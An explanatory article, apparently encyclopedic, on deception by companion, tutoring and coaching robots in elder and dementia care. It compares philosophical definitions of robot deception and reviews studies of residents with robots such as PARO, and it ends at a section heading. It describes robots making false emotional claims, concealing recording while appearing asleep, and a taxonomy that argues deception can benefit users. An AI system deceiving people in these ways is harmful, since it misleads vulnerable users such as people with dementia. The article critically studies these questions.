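# Deception by robot companions, teachers and coaches

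## Robots that help by keeping company, teaching and coaching

A socially assistive robot helps people mainly through social interaction, not physical work. It might lie in a nursing-home resident's lap, drill a pupil in spelling or talk a patient through arm exercises. Most such robots have lifelike cues, which are features that suggest life, feeling or thought, such as fur, blinking eyes, a voice or a phrase like "I missed you". People's responses to these cues are a large part of how the robots help. They are also why critics call the robots deceptive, though researchers still dispute what should count as deception.

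In *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (2005), Feil-Seifer and Matarić defined the field as the overlap of two older ones. Assistive robotics had mostly meant machines that physically help people with disabilities, such as robotic wheelchairs and manipulator arms. Socially interactive robotics studied robots whose main task is interaction for its own sake. A socially assistive robot interacts in order to help, and its designers judge it by measurable progress in recovery, rehabilitation or learning. One of the paper's examples was stroke rehabilitation. In one of the most effective methods, a therapist reminds and coaches the patient to keep using the affected arm, without needing to touch it. A robot that only talks and gestures could do some of that work, with much less risk of hurting anyone than a machine that moves limbs.

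### Companions, teachers and coaches

The best-known companion is PARO, a robot in the shape of a baby seal. It does not talk, but some people find its reactions to them soothing, according to Nyholm (2023) in *Social Robots and Society*. *MEMOR-E* (2026), a paper on a robot for people with Alzheimer's disease, cites earlier work in which PARO improved mood, reduced stress and increased social engagement in elder care. ElliQ, a tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, keeps people company by talking. According to Small (2026) in *'She Makes Me Laugh'*, it speaks to its users about 30 times a day, often starting the conversation itself and drawing on what they told it before.

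NAO, a humanoid about 58 centimetres tall with a stylised face and body, is a common choice for teaching. Feil-Seifer and Matarić expected robots to take on individual tutoring and class drills in spelling or mathematics, which would free the human teacher for one-to-one work. A robot can also act as a fellow learner, working through the material beside the child.

Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception in Socially Assistive Robots*, used Pepper, a larger humanoid, as an exercise coach. The robot acted as an authority figure, leading people through the kind of exercise sessions a physiotherapist might prescribe for the days between appointments.

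In practice the roles overlap. According to its maker's brochure, ElliQ provides medication reminders, blood pressure tracking and tailored exercises as well as company. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) describes other jobs that researchers have in mind for these robots, including conducting medical interviews, recording symptoms and helping patients get on with other people.

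### Why the help depends on social cues

The case for using a robot to coach exercise, rather than a printed sheet or a tablet, is that people will do more for something that behaves like a person. Winkle and colleagues found evidence for this in a laboratory experiment in which 92 people exercised with the robot Pepper and could stop whenever they liked. For some participants, Pepper's lines expressed pleasure at meeting them, excitement about working together and sympathy with how they felt about the session. For others, the lines claimed that Pepper shared all their preferences about exercise, such as whether it is better alone or in company. Both groups did significantly more repetitions than people who heard a socially neutral dialogue of the same length.

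Pepper has no preferences about exercise and was not excited, so the lines that got people to do more were literally false. This problem is central to the subject, and researchers have never hidden it. In *Socially Assistive Robots*, Mataric (2017) wrote that people readily ascribe intention, personality and emotion to robots, and that the field uses the resulting engagement to motivate and coach them.

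How lifelike a robot must look is less clear. A University of New Hampshire laboratory asked older adults in memory care units what sort of home robot they wanted, and many preferred something like a pet. The laboratory instead placed a Stretch 4, a plain wheeled robot that people compared to a coat rack, with a couple in Durham, New Hampshire. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports that the robot rolls out several times a day to prompt the husband, who has dementia and a brain injury, to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. Momotaz Begum, who runs the project, concluded that "the look doesn't matter". One household is weak evidence for that, and Stretch does have social cues. It asks its questions aloud and its screen shows a face with googly eyes, and the couple named it Robbie.

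### Anthropomorphism and its causes

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to things. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish it from humanlikeness, a property that designers put into the machine. In their example, a robot with two "eyes" backs away when someone approaches. One observer may decide that the robot is frightened, another that it is politely making room. An engineer may notice that the eyes play no part in the robot's vision and are there to make people comfortable. All three see the same design, so the differences in interpretation come from the observers.

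Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed three factors that make anthropomorphism stronger or weaker. People draw on what they know about human beings, and they apply this knowledge more readily to something with a face or a voice. They also want to understand and predict the things around them, and an intention ("it wants to play") is an easy way to explain a machine whose workings they cannot see. Finally, people want company, so the theory predicts that someone who lacks social connection will see a robot as more human than someone who has plenty. All three factors are present when a person who lives alone has a talking robot companion with a face and moods of its own.

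People may also treat machines socially without believing that the machines are social beings. In Communications of the ACM, Clifford Nass described an experiment in which experienced computer users took a lesson and a test on a computer, which then praised its own performance as a tutor. Participants who rated the tutor on that same computer gave it higher marks than those who used a different computer or paper, much as people are polite when a colleague asks them in person how a talk went. Yet they firmly denied being polite to a machine. Nass and colleagues called the general finding "computers are social actors". A robot tutor can have six features that Nass listed among the likely triggers of this behavior: language, voice, a face, displays of emotion, attention to the user, and a job that people usually do, such as teaching.

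The original finding has not held up well for computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the 1994 politeness experiment with 132 people, compared with about ten in each group in the original. In 1994 the average rating was 5.6 when people answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on a different one. In the repeat both averages were 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people get used to it, and cites work on robot tutors. Children in that work at first learned more than with traditional teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. Heyselaar also suggests that people may have been polite to both computers because they now assume that computers are connected.

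Nass's result is at most suggestive for robots. The experiment deliberately used a desktop computer that had no voice, face or name and never referred to itself as "I". Studies of robots have had mixed results. I think Nass's work still gives a reason to be careful about what counts as evidence of deception, because a person who thanks a robot is being polite and may or may not hold a false belief about it.

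### How a robot holds a conversation

Many current robots produce their speech with a language model, a program that writes text by computing which words are likely to come next. Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, describe the steps for Kim, a humanoid robot head:

1. A microphone picks up the user's speech, and recognition software turns the sound into text.
2. A memory program searches a database for stored notes close in meaning to what the user just said.
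3. The program adds the best matches to the prompt, the text that the language model works from. The prompt also holds a persona, a written description of the character to play. Kim's is an ironic, friendly android robot head.
4. The language model writes a reply.
5. A speech synthesiser turns the reply into a voice, while air-driven actuators move the head and face and the lips keep time with the sound.

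The program chooses memories by giving each note *m* the score R(m) = 50 × sim(m) + S(m), where sim(m) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the note is in meaning to the user's words. S(m) is the note's strength, which is higher for recent notes and for notes that the program has often retrieved. Closeness of meaning usually determines the choice, and strength decides between notes that are almost equally close. The program also raises the strength by up to about 70 per cent for notes that the language model has labelled as emotional, on the theory that this makes recall seem more natural. This increase can lead a robot to mention a user's bereavement before an everyday event such as breakfast.

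Such recall changes how people see the robot. Forty-three people, mostly students, watched two videos of Kim responding to the same six prompts, once without memory and once with it. For example, Kim suggested ordering pizza in the first version, but in the second it suggested ramen to a participant who liked ramen, adding "You mentioned it's your go-to comfort meal." Participants rated the version with memory as more sociable (a standardised effect of 0.60, usually considered medium), with the largest gains in trustworthiness and warmth, and as no more disturbing. However, participants had not mentioned anything to Kim. They had filled in a questionnaire a week earlier, and the researchers had copied their answers into the database. Because participants never spoke with the robot, the study measures only how a robot that remembers comes across to viewers.

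In *From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the humanoid robot Sophia a model that takes in sound and camera images directly, without a separate transcript. When the person has been silent for a while, a second model uses the camera image to determine whether the robot should start a conversation. Another program picks gestures that suit the planned reply from a library of tested postures. Software computes the facial movements from the audio of the robot's speech, and nothing in the system corresponds to a mood that the face might express.

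In dementia care, the prompt can include very personal information. At every turn, the system in *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) loads the user's profile, including meaningful activities and emotional triggers, and an estimate of the user's mood from face and voice. These inputs determine the robot's approach, such as supportive or guiding, and the language model then writes the robot's words.

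Older robots followed scripts, which made their conversation stiff. A designer wrote each line and the rules for when to use it, and sometimes an actor recorded it. In 2005, Feil-Seifer and Matarić reported that stroke patients preferred a recorded human voice to a synthetic one. They also described speech recognition in noisy places as an open problem. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a systematic review, contrasts scripted robots with language-model robots that can generate new social signals and start interactions in response to their surroundings.

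When robots followed scripts, a nurse or an ethics committee could read the lines beforehand and remove any that were deceptive, such as one telling a widow that the robot had missed her. A developer can instruct a language model not to claim feelings, but cannot read its replies before the user hears them. Some teams have kept the older safeguard. *Co-STAR* (2026) describes a robot that delivers cognitive stimulation therapy to people with dementia at home. Its developers generated all its text before deployment and used live software only to recognise the user's speech and run the session.

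### Where these robots are in use

In late 2026 socially assistive robots are on sale and used in some public programmes, but they are far from common. ABC News reported in May that, apart from robotic vacuum cleaners, the closest thing many older adults have to a caregiving robot is a smart speaker with a voice assistant. Humanoid robots are still a long way from being useful in most homes, and one that falls could injure a frail person.

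ElliQ has the clearest official backing. Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI to fill the gaps* reports that in March 2026 Washington became the first American state to let Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, reimburse its use. In a statement on PR Newswire, Intuition Robotics described the decision as a national precedent. Wisconsin, Florida and New York also provide ElliQ to selected groups. In February, Small said it had thousands of users and cited a New York State figure of a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness. That figure covers only people who used ElliQ for at least 30 days, so it leaves out anyone who disliked the robot and gave it up sooner.

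More lifelike products are on the way. In May 2026 Colin Angle, the former head of the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, unveiled a prototype of the Familiar, a furry robot whose "personality" is meant to develop as its owner spends time with it. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet substitute* (Banino, 2026) calls it "a bot you can bond with".

### Who is especially vulnerable

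Developers often build these robots for the people most open to a false impression, a mistaken belief that the robot's looks, words or behaviour encourage. Young children are one such group, and they have had little time to learn how robots work. Phillips and de Visser expect people to read more into a robot when they know little about robots, and less as they learn how it works.

A lonely person with few visitors has more reason to see a robot as a friend, and Washington's programme serves older adults who live alone. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports a pilot study by Respess, Blalock and Lobaton in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met a Pepper robot set up for conversation and emotional support. Nearly all the interviewees thought such robots could be valuable companions that ease loneliness, though many also worried about patronising or infantilising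 language.

People with dementia are less protected against mistaking a robot for a living animal, because they may forget being corrected. A person may be told that a robot seal is a machine, understand this, and forget it by the afternoon. The seal's lifelike cues can then mislead them.

Dependence is a different problem, because it affects people who may understand the robot perfectly well. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz note that people with serious health conditions rely more on others for daily life, and that those in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease may have little say in decisions about their daily lives. Somebody else then chooses the robot and its purpose. In one study they review, family carers of people with dementia wanted a robot to answer repetitive questions in their place and to distract the person when agitated. They also wanted it to act as a neutral third party that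 could get the person to take medicine, exercise or stop eating unhealthy food when the person did not want to.

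## What counts as deception by a robot

A care home resident strokes PARO, a robot seal. It turns its head towards her, blinks and coos, and she says that it loves her. Writers on robot ethics disagree about whether this is deception. Some think the answer depends on what PARO's makers intended, and others think it depends on what the resident believes. One philosopher would rather describe the scene without the word "deception".

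*Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies in which people with dementia met social robots. One describes a man called Max. A staff member showed him PARO, told him it was a social robot and explained that it had sensors in its whiskers. PARO looked at Max, cooed and wagged its back flippers. After some joking doubt, Max cheered and concluded that it liked him. Although he had been told that PARO was a robot, the staff had encouraged this belief by saying that PARO seemed to like him and was looking right at him.

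### Whether deception requires intention

The strictest definition comes from Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, a commentary on a British set of principles for robotics. One principle is that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users. Sorell and Draper define deception as "the intentional creation of false beliefs", a phrase that Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) quote and dispute in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*. Sorell and Draper also require that the robot's design make someone believe it is a real human or a real animal. Few robots are mistaken for either for more than a moment. The robot seal PARO can comfort people without anyone intending them to believe it is a real seal, so its use involves no deception under this definition.

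Sharkey and Sharkey disagree about both the intention and the belief. They accept that PARO's manufacturer never meant anyone to mistake it for a seal, and only wanted a therapeutic object that would remind people of a pet and relieve stress. But they judge deception from the standpoint of the person who holds the belief. If she thinks a robot has emotions and cares about her, they consider her a victim of deception, even if nobody meant her to think so.

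Sharkey and Sharkey support this with the philosopher Sissela Bok's distinction between lying and deceiving. A lie requires intention, but someone who passes on false information in good faith can deceive a listener without lying. They also give examples from animals. The viceroy butterfly is good to eat, but birds avoid it because it has the markings of the inedible monarch. The dark form of the peppered moth is hard for predators to see in polluted areas. Some lizards, birds and sharks feign death. None of these deceptions requires a plan. Sharkey and Sharkey cite Fallis and Lewis, who call this "functional deception".

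Their human example is doll therapy, in which carers give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia to prompt memories and conversation. The manufacturers designed the dolls as children's toys, but many recipients take them for living infants. They offer the doll food and even give up their bed for it at night.

But the butterfly and the doll support different conclusions. The viceroy's markings spread because birds misread them, so their function is to mislead birds, even though evolution has no intentions. Nobody gave the doll its features to convince an old person of anything. If the doll counts as deception, so does any object that someone mistakes for something else, such as a coat on a door that looks like a burglar in the dark.

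PARO is closer to the butterfly. Its designers wanted it to remind people of a pet, so they gave it an appealing face and made it respond to stroking. An observer can therefore describe what these cues are for without guessing whether anyone wanted a resident to believe that the robot loved them. This makes functional deception a useful middle position, since it requires less than Sorell and Draper do but still excludes pure accidents.

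Sharkey and Sharkey quote an even broader definition from Grodzinsky and colleagues, under which a machine deceives if it leads someone "to believe or behave as if" it were human or another living thing. By this definition, a robot would be deceiving anyone who thanks it out of politeness, whatever that person believes.

### Illusion as a joint performance

Coeckelbergh (2018), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, approaches the problem through stage magic. In 1993 the software designer Bruce Tognazzini had compared interface designers with magicians. He argued that a magic show has two realities: the magician's, which consists of sleights of hand and rigged equipment, and the spectators', in which the laws of nature repeatedly fail. His ethical rule is that magicians may play a supernatural character on stage but should not claim to be supernatural outside the theatre.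 By the same rule, a robot may create an illusion of warmth if its users know it is one.

Coeckelbergh objects that this leaves the spectators too passive. Just as a trick needs spectators who follow it, a robot companion needs a user who talks to it and gives it a role in her life. The designer, the user and the robot therefore produce the illusion together. In Max's case, the staff member who said that PARO liked him also helped produce the illusion, so this account describes the scene better than a definition based on a single deceiver.

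Coeckelbergh also refuses to treat the designer's description of the robot (code and sensors) as more real than the user's (a friend). When the performance succeeds, the user experiences emotions in the robot, not just the appearance of them. It fails when somebody, possibly the same user on another day, says that the emotions are not real. Coeckelbergh would then ask what is happening between the people and the machine, and whether it is good for the people.

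This approach works less well when the dispute is about a plain fact. If a daughter asks whether the robot in her mother's room is recording, the microphone is either on or off, and speaking of two narratives does not help. Coeckelbergh partly allows for this, noting that some people have more power to deceive than others and considering keeping the word "deception" for discussions of machine design.

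Sharkey and Sharkey accept part of the comparison with magic. An audience that knows something about robots can enjoy a robot show while looking for the trick. They think very young children and older people with cognitive limitations are less likely to do this. Many of the people who meet PARO belong to these groups.

### Danaher's three types

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, keeps the word "deception" but defines it without requiring that the robot has a mind. Philosophers usually define deception partly by the deceiver's beliefs and intentions. That is awkward for robots, because people disagree about whether robots have beliefs and intentions in the first place. Danaher's definition has three conditions:

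1. The robot uses a signal, such as a statement or a humanlike cue.
2. The signal violates the expectations that people normally attach to signals of that kind, most often because it is objectively false or misleading.
3. This serves some further end, which may belong to the robot or to a third party, such as its manufacturer.

The purpose behind a deception can be good, and a signal can deceive without being false. Danaher builds on work by Isaac and Bridewell, whose examples include distracting someone with an irrelevant truth and talking with reckless disregard for whether one's words are true.

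Danaher then sorts robotic deception by what the signal is about. In external state deception, the signal is about something in the world outside the robot. In superficial state deception, it suggests a capacity or internal state that the robot lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals one that the robot has. In an example of hidden state deception that Danaher takes from Kaminski and colleagues, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. The table applies the three types to invented examples.

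| Type | Companion | Teacher | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state | Tells a resident that her son will visit today, when he has no plans to come | Tells a pupil that the rest of the class has finished, when half are still working | Tells a patient that his arm went higher than yesterday, when its measurements show that it did not |
| Superficial state | Says "I missed you" after a weekend in a cupboard | Says that it finds fractions difficult too | Says that it is getting tired as well |
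| Hidden state | Closes its eyes as if asleep while its microphone stays on | Looks down at a book while a camera films the class | Appears only to count repetitions while it also tests the patient's memory |

Later summaries have changed these definitions. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review of experiments on human-robot interaction (HRI) by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, describes superficial state deception as a robot misrepresenting its "immediate physical or surface states", and hidden state deception as a robot concealing or misrepresenting internal states such as its intentions. On that wording, "I missed you" could count as hidden state deception, because it misrepresents an internal state. Under Danaher's definitions it is superficial state deception, because the robot lacks the state it signals. The difference matters because Danaher condemns hidden state deception as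 a kind of betrayal but thinks superficial state deception is usually not deception at all.

Danaher bases this second view on a theory called ethical behaviourism. People cannot look into each other's minds, so a woman can judge whether her partner loves her only from what the partner says and does. Danaher argues that no other kind of evidence should override behaviour. If someone who looked and acted like any other adult turned out to have no brain tissue, Danaher argues, it would be hard to see why anyone should dismiss that person's feelings. If behaviour is the best evidence about humans, it should also be the best evidence about robots. On this view, people who meet a robot that behaves in every way as if it cares about them are entitled to treat the care as genuine.

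The theory is about evidence, and Danaher takes no position on what feelings ultimately are. Not every cue counts as proof. Painted eyes should not convince anyone that a robot can see. A sensible person would check whether its gaze follows her around the room and whether it can describe her clothes. Danaher looks for behaviour that is consistent and complete. A robot that shows affection on some days and acts against its user's interests on others may be a false friend. If a robot does only a few of the things a friend does, Danaher considers its affection incomplete rather than false.

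PARO does few of those things. Sharkey and Wood, in *The Paro seal robot*, describe it as having an appealing face, crying out like a seal, and responding when someone strokes or hits it. By Danaher's standard, the resident goes beyond her evidence when she calls this love. But PARO's coo is not deceptive merely because a robot produced it.

One problem with relying on behaviour in this way is that people who know why a signal occurs have extra evidence about what it means. Tears, for example, count for less when an actor sheds them on stage. PARO's designers chose its responses for their effect on people, whereas nobody designed a dog's whimper to sound like pain, so PARO's responses are weaker evidence of affection than the same behaviour in an animal. Danaher argues at length that biology and brains should not outweigh behaviour, but says much less about knowing why the behaviour occurs.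 This objection weakens the claim that outward behaviour is the best evidence available, though it does not prove that PARO feels nothing.

### Full and partial deception

Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, argues that Danaher's superficial and hidden types cannot be separated, because people infer hidden states from superficial ones. A robot that fakes empathy also conceals its lack of empathy, and one that fakes pain conceals that it cannot be hurt. A robot that holds its chin and pretends to puzzle over a question hides that it could have answered at once.

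The puzzled robot is Sætra's best example. By signaling a difficulty it does not have, it conceals its actual speed, so a single gesture belongs to both of Danaher's types. Faked empathy is a weaker example because the robot conceals only an absence, and Danaher's hidden type requires a capacity that the robot has. Sætra has shown that the types overlap, but one can still occur without the other. Deleting "I missed you" from a companion's script, for example, does nothing about a concealed microphone. Esposito and colleagues nevertheless side with Sætra. Their review merges the two types into one category, deception about the robot's own state, and contrasts it with deception about the outside world.

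Sætra's own categories are based on how the robot affects the person. Full deception means that someone believes, consciously and subconsciously, that the robot is something else, such as a human or an animal. Partial deception means that someone rationally understands what the device is but cannot help reacting to it as if it were real. Sætra compares this with evidence that people behave less antisocially near a poster of eyes, even though nobody thinks the poster can see. For Sætra, an attempt to deceive does not count as deception if it misleads nobody, and intention matters less than what the person expected and experienced.

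Partial deception need not involve a false belief. Danaher's paper describes Damiano and Dumouchel's argument that emotional cues trigger immediate reactions in people without any belief about what the robot feels. On their view, someone who smiles at PARO while knowing that it is a machine has made no mistake. Wang and colleagues also do not count it as deception when people willingly suspend disbelief, knowingly playing along with a robot as if it were alive. They reserve the word for cases in which slower reasoning fails to correct a person's quick impression. Sætra responds that subconscious reactions are by definition involuntary, so playing along cannot fully explain them.

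An observer on a ward would struggle to apply these distinctions, because a person who smiles and pats the robot on the head may be playing along, reacting involuntarily or mistaken. The same person can also move between these responses. Wang and colleagues quote someone with dementia who asked PARO whether it was a friendly little seal and told it "I love you", but who also remarked, while scratching its tummy, that its batteries were in there and that it was not dead yet.

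### Who is deceived, for whose benefit and by what means

The roboticists Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, began from the idea that deception could be a useful ability for robots, as it is for people. Their taxonomy appeared in *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (2013). As Esposito and colleagues summarise it, it has three dimensions with two options each:

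- The robot may deceive a human or a non-human, such as another machine.
- The deception may be self-oriented, for the deceiver's benefit, or other-oriented, for the benefit of someone else.
- The means may be physical, through the robot's body, or behavioural, through what it does.

Combining the options gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types. In a summary of her doctoral work, *Robot Deception*, Shim compares other-oriented deception to telling a friend that she looks great today, and argues that a social robot's main reason to deceive should be to benefit the person it deceives. Shim and Arkin (2016) later looked for situations in which a robot's deceptive feedback could help people, in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*.

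The taxonomy classifies deceptions but provides no test for whether something is a deception. Its second dimension is also hard to apply to commercial products. A robot that keeps a lonely man talking may do him good and also persuade him to renew his subscription, which benefits the robot's maker but not the robot. For such cases, Danaher suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. The question is named after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano writes the love letters that his handsome colleague Christian sends to Roxane. She falls in love with the wrong man because she cannot tell whose feelings the letters express.

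### The verdicts on PARO

Applying the definitions to the resident's case requires a few more details. Quartz's *Robots could save the world from its aging problem* reports that some care staff explain that PARO is a robot, while others just say "this is Paro". Suppose the resident's nurse said only "this is Paro". The resident sincerely says that PARO loves her.

| Definition or taxonomy | Is this deception? | What would change the answer |
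|---|---|---|
| Sorell and Draper | No. Nobody set out to make her believe that PARO is a live seal. | Someone presents PARO as a live seal and wants her to believe it. |
| Sharkey and Sharkey | Yes. She believes that a machine cares about her. | She is joking or playing along. |
| Coeckelbergh | The word adds little. PARO, the nurse and the resident create the scene together. | The better question is whether the scene is good for her. |
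| Danaher | Usually not. The coo is not false merely because a robot made it. | PARO's other behaviour contradicts the affection, or the coo distracts her from a hidden recorder. |
| Sætra | Yes. It is full if she takes PARO for an animal, and partial if she knows what it is but reacts as if it were alive. | She does not react to PARO as if it were alive. |
| Shim and Arkin | The taxonomy gives no verdict. If this is deception, it is other-oriented, aimed at a human, and uses both body and behaviour. | It becomes self-oriented if its purpose is to benefit the maker or the home. |

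Much of the disagreement arises because "it loves me" can express different beliefs. The resident may think that PARO is a seal, or that it is a robot of a kind that can love people. Sorell and Draper require the first belief for deception. The second does not fit Sætra's categories well, because the resident knows that PARO is a robot but does not understand what sort of thing a robot is. Only Sharkey and Sharkey clearly count the second belief as deception. It may also be the more common mistake, since telling someone that PARO is a robot corrects the belief that it is a seal but does not explain what a robot can feel.

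Whether a case counts as deception under Sorell and Draper's definition also depends on whose intentions count. Sætra holds that a robot cannot itself deceive anyone, and compares it to a costume that its designer wears at a masquerade. On this view, the relevant intentions are those of people, including carers as well as designers. In one study that Wang and colleagues reviewed, staff and an experimenter treated Hiro, a baby-like robot, as a human baby in front of people with dementia, and asked these people whether they would mind looking after "this baby". One woman with severe dementia repeatedly touched the robot's crotch when it cried, apparently to check its nappy. If the staff wanted participants to believe that Hiro was a baby, their behaviour meets Sorell and Draper's requirement of intention, whatever Hiro's designers intended.

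People can also foresee that a robot will cause a false belief without wanting it to. A company that sells robot pets to dementia wards can read in the research that some residents will try to feed them, and it may regret this but go on selling them. Sorell and Draper's phrase "intentional creation" does not obviously apply to such a company, even though it foresees the false beliefs. Sætra would hold the company responsible, and writes that producers have no excuse for causing deception "intentionally, or neglectfully".

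Intention is even harder to establish when a robot runs on a language model. An investigator can ask the person who wrote a scripted "I missed you" what the line was for, but a language model can produce the same words without anyone having decided that this user should hear them. A definition that requires someone to intend each false belief would exclude most of these sentences. Sætra's view covers them, because it holds the people who made a machine unpredictable responsible for what it does, even when they could not have foreseen it.

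### What makes the belief false

Nearly all of these arguments depend on the assumption that PARO does not love the resident. Sharkey and Sharkey state it openly, writing that robots are not alive, sentient or capable of feelings, now or in the foreseeable future. The psychologist Sherry Turkle, whom Danaher quotes, goes further, holding that "simulated feeling is never feeling".

Some recent authors are more cautious, although the caution can be hard to maintain. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani propose four levels of deception according to how human a system claims to be. They say in a footnote that they "intentionally remain agnostic about AI sentience", but in the main text they say that a machine cannot at present have emotions or intentions, and they call artificial selfhood an explicit lie. Someone who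 is undecided about whether a system has experiences cannot be certain that its reports of emotion are false. Babel and colleagues need either a firmer view about sentience or a reason why emotions of the relevant kind are impossible even if sentience is possible.

Whether a robot has feelings matters under some definitions of deception but not others. It doesn't affect Sorell and Draper's requirement that someone mistake the robot for a real human or animal, because a robot seal with feelings would still not be a seal. The same holds for Sætra's full deception. External state deception is also unaffected, since the robot's feelings have no bearing on whether a son's visit takes place. But Sharkey and Sharkey's verdict on the resident depends entirely on the robot's feelings, because she would be right if PARO did love her.

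Danaher's superficial type of deception also requires that the robot lack the state it signals. Ethical behaviourism is meant to make this manageable by letting people judge from behaviour whether the robot has that state, without first settling what feelings are. Coeckelbergh avoids the question because he does not ask what the robot is really like apart from people's dealings with it.

Concealing a camera or microphone is hidden state deception whether or not the robot has feelings. If a robot did have feelings, it would also commit this kind of deception whenever it assured its user that it was only a machine and felt nothing, because it would be concealing a state that it has. Many people recommend that assurance as a protection against deception, but it protects users only if it is true.

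The uncertainty makes little practical difference for PARO. The resident claims that the robot loves her in particular, which goes further than claiming that it has some kind of experience. A coo that follows a touch on its fur is very poor evidence of such love, even for someone who thinks that machines might one day feel.

Talking companions are a harder case because they can claim almost any feeling. But a critic does not have to prove that the feeling is absent, because Isaac and Bridewell's category of speech with reckless disregard for the truth includes statements that might turn out to be true. A company that has its robot say "I missed you" every Monday, with no evidence that the robot misses anyone, is being reckless in this sense whether or not robots can have feelings.

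## How companion robots come to seem alive

Very little movement is enough to make an object look alive. When Heider and Simmel showed people an animation of triangles and circles, the viewers described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites this result alongside an evolutionary explanation from Justin Barrett, who studies the cognitive origins of religion. An animal loses little by mistaking a windblown bush for a predator, but it may die if it fails to recognise a real one. Natural selection could therefore have favoured minds that detect living agents too readily.

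That explains a first impression, but not why someone would still think an hour later that a robot cat was hungry. Much of the evidence on this comes from people with dementia. Wang and colleagues searched six databases for work from the previous ten years and reviewed 26 studies, which included 558 participants with dementia and 21 different robots.

### Breathing, blinking and rolling over

Some lifelike cues imitate a living body. Rouaix and colleagues programmed the humanoid NAO to sway slightly whenever it was not talking, so that it appeared to breathe. Some robot pets have a simulated heartbeat, others blink, and Ryan, a talking robot with an animated woman's face, tells people it is feeling hungry. Simulated breathing and heartbeats can continue when the robot would otherwise be still.

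Once a robot has seemed alive, people can mistake its stillness for illness or death. One care home resident called an unresponsive robot dog "dead, poor old sod", and others thought that Miro, an animal-like robot, might be sick when it was switched off. A woman asked whether a Joy for All cat, an inexpensive robot pet, was injured, because she had never seen it jump or walk. Other people felt the hard body under its fur and also concluded that it was injured. Wang and colleagues suggest that machine-like features could help to break the illusion of life, but in these cases people took such features as symptoms.

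A second group of cues suggests social intentions. Robot cats and dogs roll onto their backs as if inviting a tickle, and NAO politely asks people how they feel. The intentions people see may have little to do with the design. In conversations from two studies, people discussed what a robot intended without asking whether it intended anything. When the small humanoid QT blinked in one study, two people with dementia debated whether it was winking or blinking at them, and what it expected in return. In the other, one person thought Furby, a furry toy robot, was laughing because she was tickling its belly, while someone else thought it was laughing at her face.

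Twelve of the 21 robots also looked like an animal or similar creature, and eight looked like a human. In 14 studies the robots made wordless sounds such as meowing, barking or a baby's crying. Many had large eyes, rounded faces and oversized heads, a combination psychologists call baby schema, which prompts people to give care. Wang and colleagues suspect that this response can override what a person knows about the robot. They cite researchers who call cuteness a "dark pattern", a design that steers people's behaviour without their full awareness.

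Touch may matter as much as looks. People can hold, stroke and carry a robot cat as they would a real one, and several studies reported that this brought back memories of pets they had owned. Wang and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that these memories make the robot seem more alive because the person is already used to treating something like it as a pet.

### What people with dementia said and did

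Wang and colleagues sorted people's responses into six patterns, with examples such as these:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Attributing biological traits | Taking a robot baby's crying as a sign of hunger |
| Attributing an age or gender | Saying that Pepper "must be eleven or twelve years old" |
| Attributing thoughts and feelings | Saying that a robot cat was worried at first but soon calmed down |
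| Giving the robot a social role | Fetching books to discuss literature with Telenoid, a remotely operated robot, as if it were a student |
| Showing empathy and care | Screaming and searching for a robot dog after staff took it away to clean it and change its battery |
| Wavering about what the robot is | Treating a robot cat as a machine on some days and as a real cat on others |

Some people enjoyed caring for a robot. A carer recalled a woman on a puréed diet who liked feeding a robot cat. In a study by Pike and colleagues, however, some people took the cat's meowing as a request. They became distressed when they could not work out how to meet it, although the robot had no needs to meet.

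The wavering is the most informative of the six patterns because it shows that a correct belief does not always last. Gustafsson and colleagues gave JustoCat, a robot cat that purrs and seems to breathe, to four people with severe dementia over seven weeks. The carers presented it as a robotic pet and said it was not a live animal, but one participant recognised it as a robot on some days and took it for a real cat on others, apparently because of the purring and breathing. In a study by Thunberg and colleagues, carers said most residents understood that the robot pets were not real animals, but often came to believe they were real when they moved.

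This evidence shows that such beliefs occur, but not how common they are. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 558 people responded in each way, and staff are more likely to remember a resident who tried to feed a robot than one who ignored it. The review also has limited information about severe dementia, although several of the studies suggest people in the later stages are easier to mislead. Of the 164 participants whose stage Wang and colleagues could count, 93 had mild dementia and only 22 had severe.

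### Why the evidence cannot isolate a cue

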